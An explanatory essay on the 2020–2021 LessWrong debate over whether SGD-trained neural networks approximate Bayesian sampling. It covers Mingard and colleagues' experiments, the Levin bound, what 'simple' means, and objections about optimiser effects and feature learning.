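# The LessWrong debate on whether neural networks trained by gradient descent are approximately Bayesian, 2020–2021

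## What the posts claimed and what the experiments measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a label, and its parameters determine which label each image gets. Training usually starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a term that here includes close variants such as Adam. A network generalises if it gives correct answers on examples it was not trained on.

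It is odd that large networks generalise, because they tend to have far more parameters than training examples and can fit almost any labelling of the training data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2016 experiment in which networks reached zero training error on photographs with random labels, with a moderate increase in computation. Such a network can also fit the correct labels in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of which give useless predictions for new photographs. Yet training tends to find one of the few that predict well. Inductive bias is whatever makes training more likely to produce one function than another when both fit the training data.

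Chris Mingard, the Oxford researcher who is first author of that paper, illustrates the problem with five points near a sine curve. A polynomial with 51 parameters goes through all five but is badly wrong elsewhere. A network with more than 10,000 parameters also goes through all five and stays fairly close to the curve between them. When Mingard added some awkward extra points, the same network fitted those too, so it does not stay close to the curve for lack of flexibility.

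### The posts and the papers behind them

That illustration comes from *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, which Mingard published on the website Towards Data Science. Mingard's second post there, *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, covers networks before training. Joar Skalse, an Oxford doctoral student and co-author of the research, then brought the work to LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI risk, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Skalse's short post, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, was up by 29 December 2020, when another LessWrong post linked to it. In it, Skalse sets out the puzzle, links to Mingard's first post and three papers, gives Mingard and Guillermo Valle-Pérez the main credit, and briefly explains why alignment researchers should care. A later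 edit added a link to Mingard's second post. By May 2021, LessWrong also had a longer summary by someone outside the research team, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, and Mingard was answering critics in its comments.

In the oldest of the three papers, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis repeatedly gave a small network random parameters and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up vastly more often than others, and the frequent ones were simple. To extend this result to trained networks, they made an assumption, which they labelled informal, that SGD samples the parameter settings with zero training error close to uniformly. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues then proved a form of the bias for the simplest kind of network in *Neural networks are a priori biased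 towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019). Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption about SGD in the 2020 paper. They submitted it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in June 2020, and the journal published it in February 2021, so the LessWrong debate began while the paper was awaiting publication.

The claim is that simple functions take up far more of a network's parameter space than complicated ones, and that SGD ends at a function with a probability roughly proportional to the space it takes up. If the patterns in real data are also mostly simple, networks generalise well mainly because of their architecture and initialisation, with SGD playing a minor role. This explanation requires both parts of the claim. If functions that generalise badly filled large regions of parameter space, sampling by size would often produce them, and if SGD's results did not depend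 on size, the sizes would not explain how trained networks behave. Participants in the debate also disagreed about what "simple" means.

### Prior, posterior and what SGD does

A function, in this debate, is just an input-output relation. Two networks with different parameters compute the same function if they give the same output for every input under consideration. The parameter-function map, M, assigns to each parameter setting θ the function that the network then computes. The volume of a function f is the share of parameter space that M sends to f, weighted by the distribution P_par that supplies the random starting values. This is the same number as the probability that a randomly initialised network computes f, before it has seen any data. In Bayesian terms it is the prior:

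P(f) = ∫ P_par(θ) dθ, over all θ with M(θ) = f

The prior can be extremely lopsided. The test case in Mingard's second post was a network that sorts 100 images of handwritten digits into odd and even. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label the images, so each would have a probability of about 10^−30 if all were equally likely. In ten million random initialisations, the most common labelling had a probability of about 0.05.

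Now bring in a training set S. Write P(S|f) = 1 if f gets every example in S right, and 0 if it gets any wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) · P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit S. Conditioning on S rules out every function that makes a mistake on the training set, then scales up the probabilities of the remaining functions until they sum to one. This preserves their ratios, so if two functions both fit S and one has a thousand times the volume of the other, it is still a thousand times as probable. A bias in the untrained network could therefore carry through to the end of training. An impractically slow learning algorithm called random sampling works on the same principle, drawing parameters at random until it finds a set that fits S perfectly. P_B(f|S) is the probability that it ends at f.

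Nobody trains networks like that. For SGD the corresponding quantity is

P_SGD(f|S) = ∬ P_SGD(θ₁|θ₀, S) · P_par(θ₀) dθ₀ dθ₁, over all θ₀ and all θ₁ with M(θ₁) = f

where θ₀ is the starting point and θ₁ is the point at which training first reaches zero error on S. It measures, roughly, how much of the space of starting points drains into f.

The word "Bayesian" in the titles refers to a near-equality between P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S), not to a network applying Bayes' rule. We shouldn't expect this near-equality of every learning algorithm, since SGD moves downhill from wherever it starts, while random sampling does not move at all. The informal argument for it, which is plausible but needed to be tested by measurement, is that a function with a huge region of parameter space probably also has a huge catchment area around that region. If the regions differ in size by dozens of orders of magnitude,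 other influences on where SGD goes may not matter much.

### An example small enough to do by hand

In the comments under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, drocta began a useful worked example with a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, that takes two binary inputs a and b. Its output is 1 if xa + yb + z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its three parameters are the weights x and y and the bias z. All three are drawn uniformly from a cube centred on zero.

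There are four possible inputs and therefore 16 functions, each of which corresponds to a set of inequalities. For AND (output 1 only when both inputs are 1), they are x + y + z > 0, x + z < 0 and y + z < 0. The volume of AND is the fraction of the cube in which all three hold. If the cube runs from −1 to 1 on each axis and z = −w, with w between 0 and 1, the inequalities confine x and y to a triangle of area w²/2. Integrating this area over w gives 1/6, and dividing by the cube's volume of 8 gives 1/48.

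Drocta calculated this volume and the volumes for OR and one of the constant functions. The same kind of calculation gives the rest. The last two columns show what happens when the training set has two examples, f(0,0) = 0 and f(1,1) = 1.

| Function | Prior (volume) | Fits both examples? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 13/48 | no | 0 |
| Always 1 | 13/48 | no | 0 |
| AND | 1/48 | yes | 1/7 |
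| OR | 2/48 | yes | 2/7 |
| Copy the first input | 2/48 | yes | 2/7 |
| Copy the second input | 2/48 | yes | 2/7 |
| XOR and its negation | 0 | no | 0 |
| The other eight, together | 15/48 | no | 0 |

The two constant functions fill more than half the cube. This surprised drocta, because a constant function requires four inequalities and AND requires only three. XOR (output 1 when exactly one input is 1) has zero volume, since no setting of a perceptron's parameters computes it. Four functions fit the two training examples, with a combined volume of 7/48, and dividing each of their volumes by 7/48 gives the posterior. OR is twice as likely as AND both before and after conditioning on the examples.

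Whether such a prior helps depends on which function is correct. If it is OR, a perceptron chosen by random sampling gets the two unseen inputs wrong 3/7 of the time on average, slightly better than a coin flip. If it is AND, the figure is 4/7, slightly worse. The claim about real networks is that the prior's bias is enormously stronger and usually favors the correct function.

### The main experiment

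Mingard and colleagues trained a network to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. They trained it on 10,000 images, stopped after the first pass through the data that left it with no training errors, and recorded its labels for 100 other images. They did this a million times, each time from new random parameters. The frequency of each string of 100 labels is their estimate of P_SGD(f|S).

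John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, was reasonably confused about why the experiment needed test data, since the definitions of P_B and P_SGD do not mention any. Comparing how much probability each method gave to the correct test answers would have tested a different claim, and it was not obvious to him that the result would bear much on the original one. His optimistic guess was that the experiment used the test images only as realistic points at which to compare functions, and did not use their true labels.

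Skalse, commenting under the username logical lunatic, replied that the guess was right. A network can express uncountably many functions over the full space of possible inputs, so no experiment would ever find the same one twice. To count functions, the group had to group them into "sensible buckets" according to the labels a network gives to 100 held-out images. The true labels of those images are used only to count the mistakes in a given bucket. The two unseen inputs in the perceptron example defined four buckets in the same way, and 100 images define about 10^30.

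The buckets are still coarse, because two networks in the same bucket agree on 100 images but may disagree on any number of others. All 100 images come from the same collection as the training images, so the comparison doesn't show how the networks would treat unusual inputs. Mingard and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of test images would require roughly squaring the number of samples, which made a finer comparison impractical. They also tried other sets of 100 images and found similarly close agreement.

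The other half of the comparison, P_B(f|S), was harder to estimate. Random sampling would have meant drawing parameters until a draw labelled all 10,000 training images correctly, many times over, which would take impossibly long. The group instead approximated it with the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). As the layers of a randomly initialised network grow infinitely wide, its outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariances depend on the architecture. Conditioning a Gaussian distribution on known values takes only matrix algebra, which avoids the search for parameters that fit the training labels. The group coded the two classes as −1 and 1, conditioned on the training images' labels, drew a million samples of the outputs on the 100 test images, and assigned each output a label by its sign.

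The "Bayesian" side of the comparison is therefore an approximation in two respects. It assumes an infinitely wide network, while the real one is wide but finite, although Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found that Gaussian processes reproduce the relevant probabilities of finite networks well. The formula also conditions on outputs close to −1 or 1 for the training images, while P_B requires only that they fall on the correct side of zero. Neither approximation seems likely to produce a close match by accident, but nobody had run true random sampling on this task to check.

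### What came out

The networks trained with SGD and the samples from the NNGP had similar average error rates on the test images, 1.88% and 1.61%. A learner that picked uniformly at random among all the functions that fit the training data perfectly would get about half of the test images wrong. More than 50% of those 10^30 functions make between 47 and 53 mistakes, and only about one in 10^25 makes three or fewer.

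SGD and the Bayesian posterior put most of their probability on the same functions. This is stronger evidence than their similar error rates, since two methods can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's, and the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total for each method. The two probabilities for an individual function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is a good fit when the average function has a probability of 10^−30.

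In 2.3% of runs, or about 23,000 networks, SGD ended at a function that a million draws from the NNGP never produced, while only 0.04% of the NNGP draws gave a function that SGD never found. SGD was also slightly less accurate, so in this setup it seems to have added a little scatter and no improvement. That does not hold for every optimiser. Adagrad, a variant of SGD, averaged 1.53% test error when the group trained it for 64 more passes after it reached zero training error.

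The direct comparison covers only the most probable functions, because the others never appear in a million tries. To see the rest of the posterior, Mingard and colleagues constructed labellings with a chosen number of mistakes and estimated their probabilities by a further approximation. The posterior fell roughly exponentially as mistakes increased, and it varied by more than 200 orders of magnitude over the whole range. They only conjecture that P_SGD falls in the same way across that range. I would not rely heavily on that conjecture, though SGD would need a very strong bias of its own to offset such a steep decline.

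The group repeated the exercise on three other datasets, with smaller samples in places and mostly with Adam as the optimiser:

- **Fashion-MNIST** (images of clothing in two groups, again 10,000 for training and 100 for testing). The correlation was strong for a fully connected network and for two convolutional networks, a type designed for images. Average errors ran from 1.96% to 2.25%.
- **IMDb** (film reviews, positive or negative). An LSTM, a type of network for sequences such as text, trained on 45,000 reviews with 50 held out. The average error was 4.28%, and the correlation was what the group called "reasonable", from only 10,000 training runs.
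- **Ionosphere** (radar measurements with 34 features, 301 examples for training and 50 for testing). The correlation was fairly good. Here the optimiser did better than the NNGP, with 4.59% against 5.41%.

The points scatter more widely in several of these runs than in the main one. Part of the reason may be the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The main experiment used squared error, for which the NNGP posterior has an exact formula. Many of the others used cross-entropy, which is more common in practice but has no such formula, so the estimate of P_B(f|S) is rougher. A reader can't tell from the plots how much of the scatter comes from this rougher estimate and how much from a real difference between SGD and random sampling.

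Mingard also wrote in his first post that the group had done little with networks in the "chaotic" regime, where the initialisation makes outputs very sensitive to small changes in the input. He thought the optimiser might matter more there. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used the transition between ordered and chaotic networks to vary the prior.

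## What "simple" means in the claim

The claim that simple functions fill most of parameter space is easy to confuse with a stronger one. It helps to separate two statements:

- A: every function with a large volume is simple.
- B: every simple function has a large volume.

The claim that networks favor simple functions could mean that every function with a high prior probability is simple, or that every simple function has a high prior probability. If a network's prior put all its weight on ten simple functions, the first reading would be true and the second false, and the network would be useless for any problem whose answer was some other simple function. The mathematical argument behind the research supports only the first reading.

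### The Levin bound

The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. No algorithm can calculate it in general. It also depends on the programming language, although switching languages changes it by at most a constant. A million zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity.

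The argument for A rests on a theorem of Leonid Levin's, which for a parameter-function map M takes the form

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(M) + constant

Skalse sketched the proof in the comments under the 2020 post. It assumes that there are finitely many parameter settings. A program that contains M can run through them all, record which function each one produces, and compute P(f) for every f. It can then build a Huffman code, which gives shorter codewords to more probable functions, so that f gets a codeword of roughly −log₂ P(f) bits. A program containing M and this codeword can therefore produce f. The shortest program for f can't be longer than that, which gives the bound.

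A function with a volume of 1/1,024 gets a codeword of about 10 bits, so it can be at most about 10 bits more complex than the map, ignoring the constant. A function with a volume of 2^−100 can be up to about 100 bits more complex than the map, but it doesn't have to be. If K(f) is small, the inequality holds for any volume, so it implies nothing about B.

In *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, Mingard writes the same bound as P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+O(1)), where O(1) covers terms that depend on the network but not on f. He acknowledges that an upper bound does not guarantee that probability varies exponentially with complexity.

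Strictly speaking, the proof does not cover neural networks, because no program can run through infinitely many real-valued parameter settings. Skalse called the bound essentially an intuition pump in this context. A commenter objected that computers store parameters as floating-point numbers, so there are only finitely many settings. Skalse agreed that the theorem applies in that sense but doubted that describing networks at that level was informative.

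### Simple functions with small volumes

Skalse also gave counterexamples to B. One is the identity function on binary numbers, which outputs whatever number it receives and has a very short program. But a fully connected network trained to copy odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones, and a network trained on one range of numbers fails outside it. The rule "each output bit equals the matching input bit" has no compact form in such a network, which has to learn the connection for every bit separately. If the last bit is 1 in every training example, a network that always outputs 1 for that bit fits the data just as well. Recognising palindromes is hard for the same reason. Skalse inferred that these functions have small volumes but gave no measurements of them. For the perceptron, XOR is simple but has exactly zero volume.

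In the comments under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, Mingard agreed that the papers show only A and said the group had not meant to claim B. He cited the identity function himself, adding that its small volume would explain why networks struggle to learn it. He expected simple functions with small volumes to exist but to be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise note that outputs drawn at random from a map typically lie close to the upper bound. This gives some reassurance about the functions that random draws produce, but less about a particular simple function that they almost never produce, which could be the one a task requires.

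Mingard was replying to interstice, a commenter who worried that "bias towards simple functions" would make LessWrong readers think of Solomonoff induction, an idealised, uncomputable method of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight and discards those inconsistent with the data. Solomonoff induction satisfies B, and interstice argued that its guarantees depend on B.

A simplified learner shows why. It predicts each new label by a vote among all the functions that fit the labels seen so far, weighted by their priors. Each wrong prediction rules out functions holding at least half of the remaining weight. The true function f* is never ruled out, so the learner makes at most −log₂ P(f*) mistakes. If every simple function has a volume of at least 2^(−K(f)−c), for some constant c, that limit is at most K(f*) + c, which is small for any simple problem. Without B there is no such limit.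 interstice observed that the proven results would be compatible with a network that could learn only linear functions.

### Evidence from small networks

The evidence that real networks have a bias towards simplicity is mostly experimental. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues studied the functions computed by a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such strings. The group sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and measured the complexity of the resulting functions with a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns in a string, as file compression does.

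All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The frequencies fitted a curve in which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. If that curve holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can directly show at most ten of those orders.

The group chose Lempel-Ziv complexity for convenience and wrote that there was nothing fundamental about it. A function's probability also correlated with the length of its shortest Boolean formula, and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. The measures correlated with one another but differed in which regularities they detected. The group left open which best captures the regularity of real-world data.

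As Mingard and colleagues pointed out in 2019, the argument from Kolmogorov complexity shows only that if a map is biased enough, the bias is towards simplicity. It doesn't explain why the map is biased. Their own proof that a bias exists covers a perceptron with n binary inputs and no bias term, whose weights are as likely to be negative as positive. Let t be the number of the 2^n possible inputs that the perceptron labels 1. By their Theorem 4.1, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n.

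The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and then picks their signs at random. For example, with two inputs and weights of size 2 and 1, the sign patterns (−,−), (−,+), (+,−) and (+,+) give t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. With n inputs, each of the 2^n equally likely sign patterns likewise gives a different t.

This produces a bias because far fewer functions have an extreme t than an intermediate one. With seven inputs, only one function has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1, so their average probability is 1/896. For each value of t near 64, the same 1/128 is divided among many more functions.

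Functions with an extreme t have low entropy, meaning that their outputs are nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s. Low entropy is a crude kind of simplicity, since the function with outputs 010101… just copies one input yet has the highest possible entropy. Mingard later called the theorem's bias towards simple functions "fairly trivial" and noted that it does not explain why 010101… appears more often than other functions with equally many 1s. The group also found a bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity among functions with the same t, but only by experiment, and it was weaker for uniformly distributed weights than for Gaussian ones.

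### Kolmogorov complexity or smoothness?

Wentworth accepted that simple functions have larger volumes but thought Kolmogorov complexity was the wrong description of "simple". He thought the relevant property was closer to smoothness, meaning that similar inputs get similar outputs. A bias towards smooth functions would help a network fill in the gaps between training examples, but not necessarily make other kinds of prediction. Smooth functions have low Kolmogorov complexity, but so do many functions that aren't smooth, just as a file that ZIP can't shrink may still have a short description. He also argued more generally that if a method can actually find functions that are simple by some measure, that measure probably excludes many of the kinds of compression that Kolmogorov complexity allows.

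Skalse replied that Kolmogorov complexity was still relevant but agreed that many functions with low complexity have small volumes. He also pointed out that the identity function is very smooth, which makes it awkward for Wentworth's proposal too. Mingard agreed completely that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure. He said the group discussed it only because of the Levin bound, which seems to describe the relationship quite accurately for several measures.

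A 2018 proof by De Palma and colleagues, cited by Mingard and colleagues, gives independent support for something like smoothness. It shows that infinitely wide networks are biased towards functions that are robust to changes in the input. Mingard and colleagues treat smoothness as a "very rough measure" of Kolmogorov complexity, so the two sides were closer than the blog posts' wording suggested.

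Rohin Shah, who ran the *Alignment Newsletter*, found the experiments on SGD much more persuasive than the complexity theory. He restated the compression argument without the term "Kolmogorov complexity": probable functions have short codes, short programs are likely under a prior over all programs, and so probable functions should generalise well. His version contains no reference to neural networks, and he thought it would apply to any machine learning algorithm.

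Skalse disagreed that the argument applies to any model. The model must have more parameters than it needs, and the map from parameters to functions must be simple compared with the functions and biased in some direction. But Skalse conceded that the argument does not identify a mechanism, and that it applies identically to all neural architectures even though convolutional and recurrent networks clearly have different biases. Shah granted that the argument was not vacuous and, based on the experiments, that its conclusion was probably mostly correct.

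Shah seems to have been right that the bound explains little. The Levin bound also applies to fitting a polynomial with far too many coefficients, because the map is simple there too, yet the result often generalises badly. A commenter under Skalse's later post on singular learning theory used this example to argue that we need to explain why neural networks give tiny volumes to fewer useful simple functions than other models do, which is a question about how close B is to being true.

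The blogger nostalgebraist objected to treating inputs as a finite set of separate items. Real inputs such as images are lists of continuous numbers, some closer together than others, and this treatment discards those distances. For example, cutting a bell curve into narrow slices and moving some of them a hundred million units away leaves its entropy unchanged, because entropy doesn't depend on where the slices are. But the original and scattered versions differ greatly in rate-distortion theory, which concerns how many bits it takes to transmit a value to within a given error. In the scattered version, a mistake about which slice a value came from can produce an error of a hundred million units.

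Skalse answered that most complexity measures roughly agree about which objects are simple, so a result that holds for several tractable measures probably holds for the ideal one. Counting also requires a discrete set of functions, as with the test images. Nostalgebraist responded that measures that agree on one set of objects may not agree after the objects are translated in a way that destroys information some of the measures need.

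The objection is strong against the entropy result, which depends only on how many outputs are 1. It is weaker against the work on images. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a convolutional network's labellings of 1,000 photographs and used the critical sample ratio, which measures how densely class boundaries are packed around the inputs. This ratio uses distances, correlated well with probability, and is close to what Wentworth meant by smoothness.

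### How strong the bias has to be

Until recently, researchers could not easily change a network's simplicity bias, so they could not rule out that some other property was responsible for good generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied this bias by moving networks from the ordered regime into the chaotic one. They again studied functions of seven binary inputs, using ten-layer tanh networks. As the spread of their initial weights grows, these networks become chaotic and their bias towards simple functions weakens.

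The group trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Networks with a weight spread of 1 generalised well when the target function was simple, while those with a spread of 8 did significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

The networks with a spread of 8 were still strongly biased toward simple functions. The group estimated that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. This is nearly what happened with a spread of 1. If the probability falls only as 2^−0.9K, the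 functions at a given level of complexity are together about 1,000 times as likely as those at a level 100 bits simpler.

This is good evidence that the strength of the bias matters, but it doesn't show which kind of simplicity matters. The group again used Lempel-Ziv complexity for the Boolean functions and the critical sample ratio for images, and wrote again that the choice of measure was not fundamental. Chaotic networks are also less smooth almost by definition, so the experiment does not distinguish Wentworth's account from one based on Kolmogorov complexity. Ard Louis, the senior author, wrote in the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor* that the result is too broad to explain fully why some architectures outperform others on particular data.

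### Simplicity of functions or of parameters

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a measure of simplicity based on the parameters themselves. At some points in parameter space, many parameters can change without affecting the function, so the network has fewer effective parameters there. The real log canonical threshold (RLCT) measures the effective number of parameters, and with enough data the Bayesian posterior concentrates where the RLCT is low. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory on LessWrong, links fewer effective parameters to simpler functions that generalise further.

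Skalse (2023), in *My criticism of singular learning theory*, replied that a low RLCT need not mean a simple function. The counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

and has to fit the single point (1, 1). The constant function f(x) = 1 is intuitively the simplest answer, but f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest RLCT. The constant term vanishes if any one of five parameters is zero, whereas the x⁴ term vanishes only if θ₁ is. There are therefore more ways to keep x⁴ and drop the constant than the reverse. The Levin bound does not forbid this, since the shortest programs for the two functions differ by only a few bits, and its constant terms can easily absorb that.

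Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, answered that the RLCT measures how hard a function is to represent with a given model's parameters, and was never meant as a model-free measure of complexity. He accepted that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse called the polynomial pathological and expected a low RLCT to go with simplicity in real networks. They still disagreed, mostly about which line of research was more promising.

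In the same post Skalse guessed that fully connected networks favour functions with low Boolean circuit complexity, roughly the number of logic gates needed to compute them. This fits the fact that such networks have no loops. A program can repeat a step a thousand times with almost no added length, while a circuit needs new gates for every repetition. But the identity function needs no gates, only wires, so a small circuit can't guarantee a large volume either. Skalse presented the guess as something for others to verify.

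In a January 2026 LessWrong discussion of deep learning as program synthesis, the post's author argued that training acts on the particular program a network implements, and that two networks computing the same function can respond differently to further training. A commenter replied that generalisation still depends on which function the network learns, but doubted that a universal preference for short programs could fully explain it, since architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples) also affect it. One possible reason is that the additive constant in Kolmogorov complexity matters more when the dataset is small. An architecture would then be like a programming language, whose influence fades with unlimited data but may largely determine what counts as simple in practice.

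## Whether the prior or the optimiser decides, and whether the answer holds at scale

Wentworth also had doubts about the scatter in the main experiment's plots. The probabilities from SGD and from the Bayesian posterior were clearly correlated, so the architecture had to supply some of the inductive bias. But many points lay well off the line of equality, and he saw no statistical measure of fit. He argued that the group could show that SGD adds little bias only by showing that little remains after subtracting the posterior's contribution.

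Mingard then wrote to Wentworth, who read the full paper and changed his mind because of an order-of-magnitude estimate. An estimate of this kind can be made from the figures that Mingard and colleagues report. A function that turns up even once in a million runs has a probability of roughly 10^−6, which is 24 orders of magnitude above the average. SGD and the posterior usually differ by less than one order, so the prior accounts for 24 orders or more and the optimiser for about one. Wentworth accepted that this could not rule out a small contribution from SGD. In a later review he called random sampling a "kind-of-silly" model of training that the papers had shown to be "basically accurate".

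Mingard and colleagues claim to answer only the question of why large networks generalise at all, not how to make a network that already generalises do better. A factor of ten is negligible for the first question, but it may matter a great deal for the second, because it can determine which of a few dozen fairly good functions training tends to find.

### Why training might resemble random sampling

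Wentworth set out a possible mechanism in a LessWrong post on models with more parameters than data. Suppose a network has k parameters and N training examples, each with one number to predict. A perfect fit has to satisfy N equations, f(xₙ, θ) = yₙ. Starting from a solution θ*, a small step dθ preserves the fit if

∇f(xₙ, θ*) · dθ = 0 for every n

These are N linear equations in k unknowns, so the parameters can move in at least k−N independent directions. The perfect fits form a surface of at least that many dimensions. The network in the main MNIST experiment has about 1.85 million parameters and was trained on 10,000 images, so the surface has more than 1.8 million dimensions.

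Where training ends on the surface of perfect fits depends mainly on where it starts. Wentworth noted that the parameters of very large networks barely change during training, so a quadratic approximation near the surface should work well. Under that approximation, the gradient is perpendicular to the surface, and gradient descent goes to roughly the nearest perfect fit. SGD's randomness adds some drift along the surface, which he expected to average out.

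The chance of ending near θ* is then the amount of starting probability that lies closer to θ* than to any other perfect fit. This depends on how much space is closest to θ* and on the average starting density in that space. If the amount of space is about the same everywhere, and the average density is close to the density at θ*, the end points follow the initialisation distribution restricted to the surface of perfect fits, which is the Bayesian posterior.

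Wentworth called his approximations hand-wavy and had not seen anyone check them directly. He found them plausible because Mingard's results seemed to require them. His argument may therefore explain those results, but it is not independent evidence for the conclusion drawn from them.

Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that, in linear regression, gradient descent from a Gaussian starting point produces exact posterior samples. Wentworth gave an example with 100 noisy points around a line of slope 1. Ordinary regression estimated the slope at 1.010. When he also treated the 100 noise values as parameters and trained all the parameters from a random start, he got 1.046, and a version with 10,001 parameters gave 1.031. The last two estimates are random draws from a narrow posterior, so they are close to the ordinary estimate.

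Real networks are not linear, and a commenter objected that gradient descent follows the local slope, can take a very crooked path and keeps no record of where it began. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) make a more precise objection in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Even in a simple quadratic valley, training shrinks the spread of parameters exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so the resulting distribution is not the Bayesian one. They think the literal claim that training samples from the posterior is "likely false for real-world neural networks". They endorse a weaker claim, that training picks between valleys in proportion to their volume but does not sample fairly inside each one. This weaker claim is enough for Mingard and Skalse's argument if all the points in a valley compute nearly the same function.

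### Where SGD and the posterior differ

The 2020 paper contains considerable evidence that the optimiser matters. With Adam and cross-entropy loss on MNIST, the average test error was 1.13% when each training step used a batch of 32 images, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches instead generalised better. The largest of these effects more than doubled the error, but every network's error was still far below the 50% expected from a random fit.

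The near-equality held less well with noisy labels. Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels and compared predictions on 50 test images. The trained networks averaged 13.4% error, against 5.80% for the NNGP. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks' probability, so training usually produced functions that the NNGP did not.

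The group's explanation is that noisy labels weaken the posterior's bias, so differences in volume no longer outweigh the other influences on training. This fits the informal argument about catchment areas but restricts the claim to tasks with a strongly biased posterior. SGD did worse than the NNGP in this run, so the result does not support the idea that SGD has a helpful bias of its own.

The paper also compared both methods with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which models gradient descent in very wide networks as linear regression on fixed features. The NTK's average error, 1.69%, fell between those of the other two. But the functions it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability. Oddly, this model of gradient descent matched SGD less well than the model of random sampling did. The group had no firm explanation but suspected the NTK's infinitely small learning rate.

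Rohin Shah argued that SGD and random sampling cannot be literally equivalent, because he did not expect random sampling to show double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets larger or trains for longer. He thought this difference was compatible with the paper's claim, since most of the bias could still come from the architecture and initialisation. Skalse basically agreed, and added that the near-equality holds only for some initialisations. If every weight starts at zero, for example, there is no random prior for SGD to follow.

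Skalse also argued more broadly for the prior, saying it would be strange if Gaussian processes and trained networks succeeded for entirely different reasons, since they correspond closely and both generalise even though they can express almost anything. However, the paper cites Wenzel and others (2020), who found larger differences when they approximated finite Bayesian networks directly.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, took the results as strong evidence that SGD was the wrong place to look for inductive bias. But he wondered whether this would hold at larger scale, since more gradient descent might reveal more of its quirks.

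### Feature learning

The most detailed argument about scale came from interstice, in a LessWrong post and later in the comments under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*. In feature learning, a network's intermediate neurons come to represent things like curves, elements of grammar or cars during training. This seems to matter for transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one task and then adapt it to another, often with much less data.

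NNGP and NTK models can't learn features. In the NTK limit, the output is a sum of contributions from a huge number of neurons, so a tiny change in each one is enough to change the output. The change in each neuron goes to zero as the width goes to infinity, so a car detector would have to exist at initialisation. In the NNGP, conditioning on the training data changes the distribution of outputs but not the distribution of what intermediate neurons compute. Random sampling in a very wide network is equivalent to the NNGP, so interstice doubted that SGD would keep resembling random sampling on tasks that require learned features.

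Wentworth accepted the proof but distrusted the interpretation. He suggested that the useful features might be combinations of many neurons, which could change even if no single neuron did, and he wanted to see interpretability and transfer experiments on NTK models. interstice replied that for almost any combination, the change would be tiny compared with the original activity. Wentworth found one study that seemed to show transfer with an NTK, but interstice read it and reported that it used the kernel of a network already trained with SGD.

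interstice also described a study that compared ordinary finite networks with NTKs computed from those same networks. The NTK was less accurate by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR (small colour photographs) and 18% on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Widening the networks reduced the gap without closing it. This moved Wentworth moderately towards interstice's view. The figures are good evidence that the NTK breaks down on harder tasks. They are weaker evidence about random sampling in finite networks, which the study, as interstice described it, did not test.

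Mingard replied that features are not what makes networks generalise. Suppose we draw all the layers except the last at random and freeze them, then draw the last layer at random until the network fits the data. He argued that this gives the same posterior over functions as randomly sampling the whole network, provided we discard frozen layers that do not allow a fit. Learning features would then add nothing to the inductive bias.

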